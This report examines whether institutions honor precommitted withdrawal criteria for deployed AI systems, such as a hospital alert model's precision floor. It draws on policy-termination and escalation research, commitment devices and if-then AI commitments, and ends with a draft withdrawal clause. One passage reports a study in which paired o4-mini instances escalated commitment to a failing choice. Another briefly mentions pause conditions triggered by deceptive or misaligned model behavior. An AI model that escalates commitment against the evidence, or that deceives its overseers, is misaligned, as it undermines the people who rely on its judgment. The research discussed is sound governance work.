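# Do precommitted withdrawal criteria for deployed AI systems get honored?

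## What a withdrawal criterion is and what counts as honoring it

A withdrawal criterion is a date or condition, set by an institution before or at deployment, that requires the institution to take an AI system out of use. Suppose a hospital runs a model that warns nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The committee that approved the model wrote down that the hospital would switch it off if its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, fell below 30% in any month. Two years later, precision falls to 26% for a month. By then the night shift has planned its rounds around the alerts, and the vendor is promising a fix. Hospitals, governments and AI developers all write rules of roughly this kind. It is much less clear how often they follow these rules when doing so means giving something up.

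The drop below 30% is the trigger, the event or measurement that brings the criterion into force. A trigger "fires" when its condition comes true, whether or not anybody notices. The decider is the person or body with authority to declare that it has fired, presumably the committee in this case. The default is what happens to the system if nobody decides; software on a hospital server usually keeps running. The fallback is whatever replaces the system after a withdrawal, perhaps an older scoring chart or more frequent manual checks. An override is any act that keeps the system running after the trigger has fired.

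### Four kinds of criterion

The simplest criterion is a date. A sunset clause ends a law, program or permission on a set day unless someone acts to renew it. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests a similar rule for health AI whose performance nobody can monitor, with a short-term license followed by revalidation. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, a letter about sepsis alerts in emergency departments, wants time-limited pilots so that a tool does not keep running indefinitely just because someone installed it. Dates are hard to dispute, but they end good systems as well as bad ones.

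The hospital's 30% rule is based on measured performance instead. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centers, recommends floors of this sort, below which a tool goes offline "regardless of workflow integration costs". Many similar rules don't require withdrawal. In *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe the program at a Toronto children's hospital and say that a fall in precision or in sensitivity (the share of true cases the model catches) might be grounds for adjusting the model. A worked example of a clinical triage agent in *Policy Cards* (2025) sets a precision target of 0.9 over 30 days for the cases that the agent escalates to clinicians, but a separate list of forbidden events triggers the plan for backing the agent out. A target, or a threshold that just starts a review, becomes a withdrawal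 criterion only when someone adds a requirement to switch the system off if the target is missed or the threshold is crossed.

Those forbidden events, which include issuing a diagnosis autonomously and triaging a patient without vital signs, are risk-based criteria. A single occurrence meets the criterion, even if the system's average performance is good. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly lists a confirmed adverse event as grounds for suspension, along with poor performance and a request from the ethics board.

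A non-compliance criterion applies when the operator misses a requirement, such as a deadline for a risk assessment, even if the system works well. The operator then has to stop running the system until the assessment is done. Violations of this type are the easiest to fix without changing the system.

### Rollback, retirement and non-deployment

Several other events look like withdrawal and would distort a count of withdrawals if included. One is rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes how rollback is used on PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging models in hospitals. After a breach, the model is first revalidated in silent mode, where it runs without clinicians seeing its output, and is rolled back if the problem persists. Whether a rollback honors a criterion depends on what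 the criterion covers. Going back to version 2 of a model is a withdrawal if the criterion covers only version 3. If it covers the whole alert system, the rollback is an override, because the hospital has kept the system running.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends "stop thresholds" that can lead to a temporary suspension, with revalidation before the tool returns to use if the change warrants it. It seems reasonable to count a suspension as honoring the criterion if the system stays off until it meets a condition written down beforehand.

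Commercial retirements are common, but they are mostly irrelevant to whether withdrawal criteria are honored. The vendor normally has a newer product to sell and may choose the date only after release, so counting these retirements as honored criteria would make the record look better than it is. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) uses a census of 22 model retirements at three providers, with a median of 16.4 months from release to retirement. Such retirements go ahead whether or not people still depend on the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists 172 papers that relied on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 of which came out after the company had retired it in October 2025. Some announced dates are also not deadlines. The census lists one planned retirement as "no earlier than" October 16, which assures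 customers that the model will last until then but doesn't commit the vendor to retiring it afterwards.

In one of the few published hospital tallies, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) report ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications at the University of Wisconsin's health system (*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*). They use "retirement" to mean removing a tool that worked but that the hospital no longer needed. One retired model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor, and it became unnecessary when volumes rose and the department raised its daily staffing. The non-deployment was a model that failed its evaluation before it reached patients, when no one yet relied on it. They separate both from removal for errors or poor performance, which is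 the case relevant to withdrawal criteria. Their tally has no entry for such removals, so it is unclear whether there were none or whether they were not counted.

### Five outcomes

Once a trigger has fired, the result falls into one of five categories. The counts in the table are invented, for 20 fired triggers.

| Outcome | What happened after the trigger fired | Invented count |
|---|---|---|
| Honored on time | The institution took the system out of use by the criterion's deadline | 6 |
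| Honored late | It did so after the deadline, without a formal extension | 3 |
| Extended or waived | Someone with authority set a later deadline or excused the requirement | 7 |
| Defined away | Someone changed the system's category or the reference value, and the breach disappeared | 2 |
| Dropped or ignored | The institution abandoned the criterion or simply carried on | 2 |

"Late" needs a cutoff, because without one every ignored system could be classed as late. An analyst might class a system as ignored if it is still running one year after its deadline without a formal decision. "On time" must allow for any wind-down period that the criterion grants. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a European training text, advises briefly running a critical system alongside its replacement, and a hospital that planned this overlap in advance is not late.

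An extension is a later deadline for the same requirement, and a waiver is formal permission not to meet it in a particular case. Both leave a record that names someone. Ignoring a trigger often leaves no record and need not involve bad faith. *AI Debris* (2026) uses "paper compliance" for organizations that have governance documents but lack the capacity or clear accountability to act on them.

The hardest outcome to recognize is "defined away". An institution can reclassify the system into a category that the criterion does not cover, or re-baseline by changing the reference value so that 26% is no longer a breach. Changing a reference value is often honest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating monitoring thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes to a system. The practical test is whether the institution scheduled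 the recalibration before the breach and whether the breach under the old value stays on record.

Retuning the model can have the same effect without changing the reference value. Yan and colleagues give figures for a hypothetical project at several alert settings. At one setting, 31% of alerts are correct and the model catches 75% of true cases. At a stricter setting, 54% of alerts are correct, but the model catches 19% of true cases. If a hospital that required at least 30% of alerts to be correct made this switch the week after a breach, it would meet its requirement again with a model that misses about four in five true cases. That belongs under "defined away" unless the criterion itself offered retuning as a remedy, as Kshatri's proposed thresholds for "pausing or retuning" do.

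The table gives two rates. The strict rate counts only on-time withdrawals, 6 of 20, or 30%. The loose rate also counts late ones, 9 of 20, or 45%. The two cases that were defined away could easily drop out of the records, because on paper no breach occurred. The strict rate would then rise to 6 of 18, or 33%, though no institution had behaved any better. The treatment of waivers makes a far bigger difference. Someone who regards all seven as a proper use of the rules could add them to the nine withdrawals and report compliance in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%.

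### The denominator

All of these rates use the number of triggers that fired as the denominator. Withdrawn systems are easier to count, because withdrawals leave announcements and change logs, but dividing by them would leave out the eleven systems in the example that are still running and give an on-time rate of 67% (6 of 9). Dividing by all deployed systems would make the rate too low, because many of them have never met their condition and had nothing to honor.

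Hardly anyone knows how many triggers have fired. Many health systems would first have to find out which AI tools they are running. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, call a central, searchable inventory of clinical AI tools essential, partly to keep unknown tools out of clinical practice. Health systems would also have to measure how each tool performs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for post-deployment surveillance. Hospitals can monitor a tool that came without a plan, but *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. If ten more systems in the example had fallen below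 their floors unnoticed, the true strict rate would be 6 of 30, or 20%.

Measurement error can make a sound model appear to meet a withdrawal criterion. At the stricter setting in Yan and colleagues' example, the model raises about seven alerts a month. If each alert independently has a 54% chance of being right, then in roughly one month in six, no more than two of the seven will be right, and that month's precision will fall below 30%. The hospital's rule would therefore fire about twice a year even if nothing was wrong with the model. Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to control this kind of error through tests with explicit guarantees on false alarms and misses. Another problem would remain even with a larger sample. When a nurse responds to a correct alert and the patient does not deteriorate, the data show a false alarm, so better care can make the model's measured precision look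 worse. Yan and colleagues call this an open research question.

A few places could probably supply the denominator for the rate at which withdrawal criteria are honored. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care that specify the metric, when to review it, who must act when it changes and what they should do. A log of those reviews, including the breaches and what followed, would be roughly the dataset needed to answer this report's question.

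### Where such criteria exist

Written duties to stop or retire AI systems are now fairly common, but few specify a trigger as definite as the hospital's 30%. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Executive Office of the President, requires US federal agencies to plan to discontinue "high-impact" AI that underperforms, and to stop using it if they cannot mitigate the risk. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for processes to decommission AI systems safely, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces that wording. In the European Union, the people overseeing a high-risk system must have the authority and technical means to deactivate it, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities. *Statement 40* of Australia's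 technical standard for government AI requires agencies to write a decommissioning plan, analyze the impact and warn users, but does not specify what would trigger the plan. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have their own frameworks and usage policies. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures ranging from throttling a customer's access to shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe, and found partial versions at four vendors.

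### Evidence from other fields

Most of these rules are too new for many of their triggers to have been met, and clinical AI has few such rules. A roundtable on clinical AI, summarized in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), noted that few standardized protocols exist for managing and monitoring models over their lifetimes, including the decision to retire them. Legislatures, drug regulators, defense ministries and bank supervisors have used precommitted endings for decades, and some have recorded how often those endings were carried out.

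Experience from other fields is a fair guide when someone fixed the withdrawal condition in advance, an outsider can check whether it was met, and stopping would hurt people who have influence over the decision. The comparison also has to use the same five outcomes, because a field that counts waivers as compliance will appear to honor its criteria far more often than one that doesn't.

Even then, some differences remain. *Evaluation and Monitoring* likens AI oversight to the surveillance of approved drugs, whose makers must watch for harms that the trials missed. The comparison fits monitoring better than withdrawal, because a hospital can often reinstall last year's model, while a regulator cannot roll a drug back to an earlier version. The timescales also differ. A five-year sunset clause would outlast three successive commercial AI models with the median lifespan in the retirement census.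 Publicity also distorts the comparison, because a statute that requires an agency to list every case gives a fuller picture than AI examples that surface through a scandal or because a hospital wanted to publish a success.

The most important difference is probably the default. A law with a sunset clause lapses unless the legislature renews it, whereas the hospital's alert model keeps running unless the committee shuts it off. A high expiry rate among such laws is therefore weak evidence that the hospital will withdraw its model, unless someone has built the model to shut off by itself.

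## The view that institutions keep running what they have started

One view is that the hospital's committee won't switch off its alert model when the withdrawal criterion is met. On this view, a rule written before deployment has little force against institutional inertia, the tendency of organizations to keep doing what they already do, whatever the evidence on its merits. Political scientists have studied the problem since the 1970s as policy termination, the deliberate ending of a government program, policy or agency. In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, DeLeon (1977) wrote that scholars had few cases to work with because ending things is emotionally unpalatable and politically difficult. He gave six reasons why public programs last. In the version he published in 1978, these are people's reluctance to think about endings, the permanence that founders build into institutions,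 organizations' skill at adapting to threats, coalitions against termination, legal obstacles, and how much it takes to get a termination under way.

### Concentrated benefits and scattered costs

Suppose a program pays $10 million a year to 100 firms and costs 10 million taxpayers a dollar each. A firm will hire a lobbyist to keep its $100,000, but a taxpayer won't write a letter to save a dollar, so the program could survive even if it did nothing useful.

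The same imbalance exists on a smaller scale with the alert model. If the hospital withdraws it, the vendor may lose a contract and the night shift has to replan its rounds. If the hospital keeps it, precision of 26% instead of 30% means four more false alarms in every hundred alerts, spread over the whole nursing staff, and probably nobody would complain about them.

Eugene Bardach's *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976), a founding article in this field, makes the related point that politicians gain little from ending a program. DeLeon's *Afterward* (1997) still found that termination was hard, especially when unlikely allies with a common self-interest joined to stop it.

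This premise explains which programs survive an attack better than it shows that programs generally survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four…* (2012) compares four federal agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to its lively network of supporters. The other three closed: the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and trucking, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Four agencies that Congress had already targeted are not enough to estimate how often programs survive, but the closures show that even organized beneficiaries, such as airlines and railroads, sometimes lose or stop defending a program.

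### Judging one's own failure

When the committee declares that a withdrawal criterion has been met, it also admits that a model it approved has failed. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) tested how people behave in a similar position, using a role-play about a company selling a dangerous drug. None of the 57 groups that played the standard version would withdraw the drug, and 79% actively tried to prevent its removal. Yet 97% of people who answered a questionnaire about that decision called it irresponsible.

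The gap between the two groups is more informative than the zero, because both judged the same conduct but only one had the company's interests to look after. The role-play probably exaggerates the effect, since pretend executives face no lawsuits and may think callousness is part of the role. The result still supports the narrower claim that a decision-maker with something to lose will require stronger grounds for withdrawal than an outsider would.

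The person deciding whether to stop a system may also learn too late that it is failing. In the 1990s the London Stock Exchange abandoned Taurus, a large software project. According to *The Abilene Paradox of Escalation* (2004), a blog post, the exchange's chief executive had wanted to stop the project, but people kept assuring him that all was well. He resigned the day after he cancelled it. Anyone watching would have learned that a person who cancels a failed system can lose their job for doing so.

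### Escalation of commitment

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) reports the experiment behind the claim that people put more into a failing course of action if they chose it themselves. About 240 business students each played a financial executive at a company whose earnings were falling. Half of them decided which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for research. The other half read that someone else had already decided. Everyone then saw five more years of results. In half of each group, students saw that the funded division had done badly and the other division well, while the rest saw the reverse. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

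Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously funded division between $8 million and $10 million. Staw called this pattern escalation of commitment.

Mark Keil, a researcher on information systems, applied the idea to runaway software projects. One of his case studies (1995) describes a computer maker that spent more than a decade on a program to help its salespeople configure orders, although they hardly used it. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) later surveyed auditors, whose answers suggested that 30% to 40% of software projects involve some escalation. Such figures show that failing projects often continue, but they can't establish that personal responsibility is the reason, because a manager may also continue out of honest optimism or because the contract makes stopping expensive.

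Staw's experiment was supposed to isolate that reason, but it has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave a Polish translation of the task to 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. FORRT's entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of an atlas of replications, lists this study as a failed replication and a 2022 attempt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people react differently to bad news when it comes with a financial loss and when the original investment was theirs.

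Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it in writing, but Białek and his coauthors left that step out of the Polish study. The omission could matter because a hospital committee that approves a model normally records its reasons, so its members more closely resemble Staw's students. Even so, the effect looks too unreliable to support much of the argument.

If personal responsibility does matter, an obvious remedy is to give the later decision to someone who didn't make the first one. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross recommended this. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested it in a working organization instead of a classroom and found conditional support.

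A hospital might also consider giving the review to an AI model, which has no reputation to protect. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When the model's own first choice had done badly, it put only $4.65 million of the $20 million into that division, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the choice, which is the reverse of Staw's result. But two instances of the model often escalated when they discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. Escalation occurred in 46.2% of discussions when one instance made the final decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when the two were equals. The study tested one model, now well behind the leading ones, so it is weak evidence of how a current system would behave. Still, a hospital that plans to use a panel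 of AI reviewers has reason to test them as a group, since reviewers that judge well alone may not do so together.

### A promise that stops being the best choice

The arguments so far involve bias, self-interest or bad information. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a promise can fail without any of these. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so a government that cares about its citizens will build the dams. People foresee this and build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

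The same thing can happen with the alert model. The figures are invented, and the example assumes the trigger will fire. Keeping the manual charts in use costs the ward $20,000. If the charts are ready, withdrawing the model costs the ward another $10,000 in disruption; if they have lapsed, it costs $80,000. Leaving the degraded model on does patients harm equivalent to $50,000.

The cheapest plan is to maintain the charts and withdraw the model, which costs $30,000 in total, and the committee promises to follow it. But suppose the committee can reconsider on the day. If the ward has let its charts lapse, withdrawing the model costs $80,000 and leaving it on costs $50,000, so a committee trying to minimize total harm leaves it on. The ward can predict this, so it saves $30,000 by neglecting the charts, and the patients bear the $50,000. If the committee had to withdraw the model regardless,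 the ward would maintain the charts, which would cost it $30,000 rather than $80,000.

Everyone in this example is rational, and the committee has the patients' interests at heart. Better evidence or a more conscientious chair would not help, because continuing really is the better option by the time the trigger fires. This seems to be the hardest part of the view to answer. But Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow and difficult to change, arguing that people prepare for a rule they expect to hold. Their argument predicts failure only for criteria that leave the decider free to reconsider.

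### How often government agencies end

If institutions rarely stop what they have started, few government agencies should disappear, and for a long time the evidence suggested that few did. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a very different result. He found that 251 of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work, *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

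| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies followed | 175 that existed in 1923 | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 |
| Ended | 27 by 1973 | 251 by the end of 1997 |
| Share ended | 15% | 59% |
| Average risk of ending per year | about 0.3% | about 3.8% |

In the last row, Lewis's yearly rate is his 251 endings divided by his 6,550 agency-years. Kaufman's is the constant yearly rate that would reduce his 175 agencies to 148 in fifty years. Lewis's rate is about eleven times Kaufman's.

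Much of the gap probably comes from which agencies each of them counted. Kaufman compared snapshots from 1923 and 1973, so he missed any agency that opened and closed between those years. His 1923 snapshot also left out agencies that had already closed, so the ones he followed had survived their early years. Lewis adds that Kaufman looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be more durable than independent ones.

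Some accounts make Kaufman's agencies look even more durable by giving the deaths as 27 out of 421, or 6%. The 421 includes 246 agencies that were new in the 1973 snapshot. Those agencies had to be alive in 1973 to be listed, so none of them could count as deaths.

The two periods may also differ in how their agencies were created. Lewis notes that agencies from before 1933 were more often created by statute, and in his data, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

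Lewis's definition of an ending is also fairly broad. He counts an agency as terminated if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all change, even if some of its staff and work continue elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining functions. Lewis's 59% therefore overestimates how often governments stop doing something. Similarly, a hospital that replaces one version of its alert model with the next keeps the service running.

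Even with that discount, institutions do sometimes stop what they have started. A more defensible version of the view is that they stop for reasons that have little to do with whether the thing works.

### Whether failure is what ends them

Lewis's results fit that version. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created, which would raise a yearly risk of 3% to 5%. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. If one party created an agency while it controlled both, and the other party later controlled both, the combined increase was 236%.

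Two of his examples show that an agency's performance can be only loosely connected to whether it is abolished. In the early 1950s, congressional investigators exposed outside influence over loans at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties agreed there was a problem, but Democrats wanted to reorganize the agency and Republicans wanted to abolish it. The Eisenhower administration abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had angered members of Congress with unwelcome predictions of cotton prices, even though making such predictions was part of its job.

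But Lewis's models contain no measure of performance, so failing agencies may also have ended more often. James and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Politics of Agency Death* (2015), a study of UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies had performance targets, and missing them didn't raise the risk of termination. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly those with a lot of media attention, and the replacements performed no better.

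That is the best single piece of evidence for the view, though it concerns targets, not withdrawal criteria. No minister had promised to close an agency that missed its targets, and a minister could respond to a bad year by replacing the agency's leaders, which may well be the better response. The British record shows what happens to poorly performing agencies when nobody has committed to closing them, and a precommitted criterion is meant to change that outcome.

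The United States tried something closer to a formal test of programs in 2002, when the George W. Bush administration introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a questionnaire about each program's purpose, planning, management and results. The White House budget office used it to rate programs from "effective" to "ineffective", with a separate label for those that could not demonstrate results. John Gilmour and David Lewis, in *Does Performance Budgeting Work?* (2006), compared the scores of 234 programs with the president's budget proposals for 2004. Higher scores went with more generous proposals, but the relationship weakened once they accounted for political support. It also appeared only in departments traditionally associated with Democrats.

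A proposed budget does not end a program. That usually requires Congress, and a low PART score did not oblige anyone to close anything. Still, the partisan pattern suggests that a Republican White House acted on the scores mainly where it was less attached to the programs. On this reading, performance does matter, but mostly as an argument for people who already wanted a program ended.

The pattern is similar in Congress. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, in *After Enactment* (2010), followed federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the partisan makeup of Congress strongly affected how long programs lasted and how much money they received. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) likewise summarize the US statistical research as showing that an unfriendly majority raises the risk of termination. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program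 Termination*, had already concluded that ideology mattered more than cost or inefficiency, although he thought formal evaluation was becoming more important.

Tight budgets can keep an agency open, because closing it can cost more at first than running it for another year. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, modeled politicians who learn about an agency over time and must pay to end it. Their model predicts that terminations are least likely when deficits are high. A hospital might keep a bad alert model for the same reason if it can't afford a replacement.

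One result in Lewis's data gives some hope for precommitment. He estimates that agencies designed to be temporary had about 3.7 times the yearly risk of ending that other agencies had. Some had a single job to finish, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which disposed of the assets of failed savings institutions. Closing an agency whose work is done takes much less resolve than switching off a system that people still use, so the figure is only weak evidence that planned endings survive opposition.

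Hospitals and AI developers have no governing parties, but they do change chief executives, heads of IT and vendors. If the agency research carries over, an alert model would be more likely to be withdrawn after the arrival of a new head of IT who didn't choose it than after a month at 26% precision. More generally, withdrawals should cluster after changes of leadership or supplier, and a fired trigger should make little difference by itself. Both predictions could be checked.

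Checking it would take more than counting withdrawals. Suppose a hospital ignores every trigger but replaces its models at the pace of the commercial retirements in the earlier census, where the median model lasted 16.4 months. If the chance of retirement is the same every month, about 40% of its models will be retired within a year of a trigger firing. An analyst who counted those retirements as honored triggers would report a 40% rate for a hospital that honored none. US agencies retire only 3.8% of their systems a year, so the same mistake would add only about four percentage points to their rate. A useful test would compare systems whose triggers fired with similar systems whose triggers did not, to see whether the first group goes offline sooner.

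## The view that a criterion holds if it is written to hold

If a promise fails because the people who made it are free to reconsider, one remedy is to limit that freedom. Supporters of this view can accept most of the evidence on inertia. They would answer that it comes from institutions that had little to lose by carrying on, and that the hospital's committee would behave differently if it stood to lose a lot by overriding the criterion.

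### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller has no reason to believe him. But if he first makes an enforceable bet with someone else that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, his position changes. Buying at $17,000 would then gain him $3,000 on the house and lose him $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away, and a seller who knows about the bet can see that.

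The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes people for abandoning a plan or makes abandoning it impossible. Schelling later described one at a Denver clinic for cocaine users. A patient could write a letter confessing to the addiction, leave it with the clinic and take laboratory tests at random times. If a test came back positive, the clinic mailed the letter. This resembles a withdrawal criterion because it has a measurement, a consequence fixed in advance and someone other than the patient to carry it out.

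The philosopher Jon Elster named *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) after an ancient story about precommitment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release, and he blocked their ears with wax. The wax mattered as much as the ropes because it kept anyone who could free him from hearing the song. A hospital could use a similar safeguard by giving the withdrawal decision to someone who doesn't depend on the model and whom the vendor can't lobby.

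Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop a version of if-then commitments for AI in 2023, explains them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are ready. In his main example, the capability is advising a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer that can't keep such a model from helping attackers, or can't protect it from theft, should not deploy or even store it. Most discussion of these commitments concerns new models, but this wording would also cover a model already in use.

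Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the commitment. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than testing. The same reasoning applies to the hospital. A vendor that is confident its model will stay above the floor has little reason to object to a clause requiring it to be switched off if it falls below. The vendor's agreement is also easier to get before anyone knows whether the model will stay above the floor.

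He doesn't think writing the commitment down is enough. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns against expecting voluntary commitments "to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and it looks to outside auditors and eventually to regulation. It also says that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than risks that build up through many small incidents. A hospital model that gets slightly worse every month is a risk of the gradual kind, although counting its errors is much easier than estimating a novice's chances of building a weapon.

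Loose wording can undo a commitment before enforcement becomes an issue. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a rule written in 2020 that would pause AI development if a model showed "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior", and argues that models have now met such conditions or nearly met them. A developer bound by that rule could spend years disputing what "looks like" means and whether nearly meeting the condition counts. OpenAI's framework, as it stood in 2024, was easier to check because it allowed deployment only if a model's risk score was "medium" or lower after safeguards, although OpenAI assigned the scores itself.

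### When an override pays

A small model shows what a commitment device has to achieve. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it assumes that operators consider only the costs that fall on them. An operator overrides a criterion when

W > qS + A

Here W is the operator's loss from withdrawing the system, q is the chance that somebody notices the override, S is the penalty if they do, and A is the effort of getting permission. With W = 10, S = 30, q = 0.2 and A = 1, the expected loss from an override is 0.2 × 30 + 1 = 7. That is less than 10, so the operator keeps the system deployed. If the operator has to publish every override and q rises to 0.9, the expected loss rises to 28 and the operator withdraws the system.

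Publication doesn't have to work perfectly. In this example the balance tips once q passes 0.3. Other changes would also be enough on their own:

| Change from the starting case | Loss from withdrawing (W) | Cost of overriding (qS + A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | System stays |
| Publish overrides, so q = 0.9 | 10 | 28 | System goes |
| Double the penalty, so S = 60 | 10 | 13 | System goes |
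| Require more effort for permission, so A = 5 | 10 | 11 | System goes |
| Keep a fallback ready, so W = 6 | 6 | 7 | System goes |

The option in the last row seems the most attractive because it makes withdrawal easier without punishing anyone. It is also the easiest to neglect, as in the earlier example of the ward's charts.

Whoever makes the decision has to bear all the consequences. If a chief medical officer approves an override and the hospital pays the fine, the officer's own S may be close to zero. Publishing the approving officer's name with each override would raise it more than a larger fine would.

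In the model, a strong device deters justified overrides as well as selfish ones. If most of the loss of 10 is harm to patients who would go without a useful warning, raising the penalty for an override to 28 would force a withdrawal that nobody should want. This risk is the main argument for allowing some criteria to be overridden.

### A clause for a hospital alert

Guidance documents often call for a withdrawal clause without supplying one. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, for example, calls for public health agencies to specify in advance which thresholds would trigger retraining or suspension. The draft below sets such thresholds for a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its precision floor is 20%, lower than the 30% in the earlier example, because sepsis alerts are often wrong. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction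 in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* reports precision of up to 21% for its own model and cites 29.1% for another. The draft assumes that the hospital expects precision of about 25%.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Metric | Precision: the share of alerted patients who meet the hospital's written definition of sepsis within 24 hours of their first alert. |
| Sample | The quality office runs a check whenever another 400 patients have triggered an alert. Each patient counts once. If six months pass without a completed check, the hospital treats the check as failed. |
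| Threshold | Precision below 22% starts an investigation. Precision below 20% starts withdrawal. |
| Decider | The director of quality, who had no part in choosing the model, reviews the count within five working days. The director may correct errors but may not weigh the model's merits. |
| Default | The alerts switch off automatically 14 days after a failed check, unless the director has recorded an error in the count or the hospital has granted an extension. |
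| Extension | The chief medical officer may grant one extension of up to 30 days and must send the reasons to all staff and the board that day. |
| Frozen definitions | The definitions of sepsis and of an alert, the rules for muting alerts and both thresholds stay as they were at approval. Any change needs 90 days' notice, and the office reports results under the old and new wording for a year. A retrained model counts as a new model. |
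| Fallback | Nurses keep the manual charts up to date and use them for one shift a month. |
| Exit budget | The finance office sets aside $30,000 for the charts and the switchover. Nobody may spend it on repairing the model. |
| Return | The model may come back after it passes a check on 400 patients in silent mode. |

Whether a withdrawal criterion is met can depend on the metric it uses. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to the hospital. The model passed the usual test, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who returns above a random patient who doesn't. An oversight committee then asked how often the model's high-risk flags were correct, and found that it was less than half the time. A withdrawal clause based on AUC would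 have kept the model running while nurses learned to ignore it.

Definitions need to be fixed in advance because small choices about what to count can change the result a lot. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a widely sold sepsis model and accounted for temporary muting of alerts, which many hospitals allow staff to do. With muting included, the AUC fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A hospital could therefore pass or fail the same model by changing how it treats muted alerts. People may also disagree in good faith about what to count, since conflicting definitions of success often coexist in complex organizations, as Keyes and colleagues observe.

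A frozen definition can go out of date. As a compromise, the 90 days' notice and the double reporting let the hospital improve a definition but stop it from using the new one to keep a model in use that has just failed under the old one.

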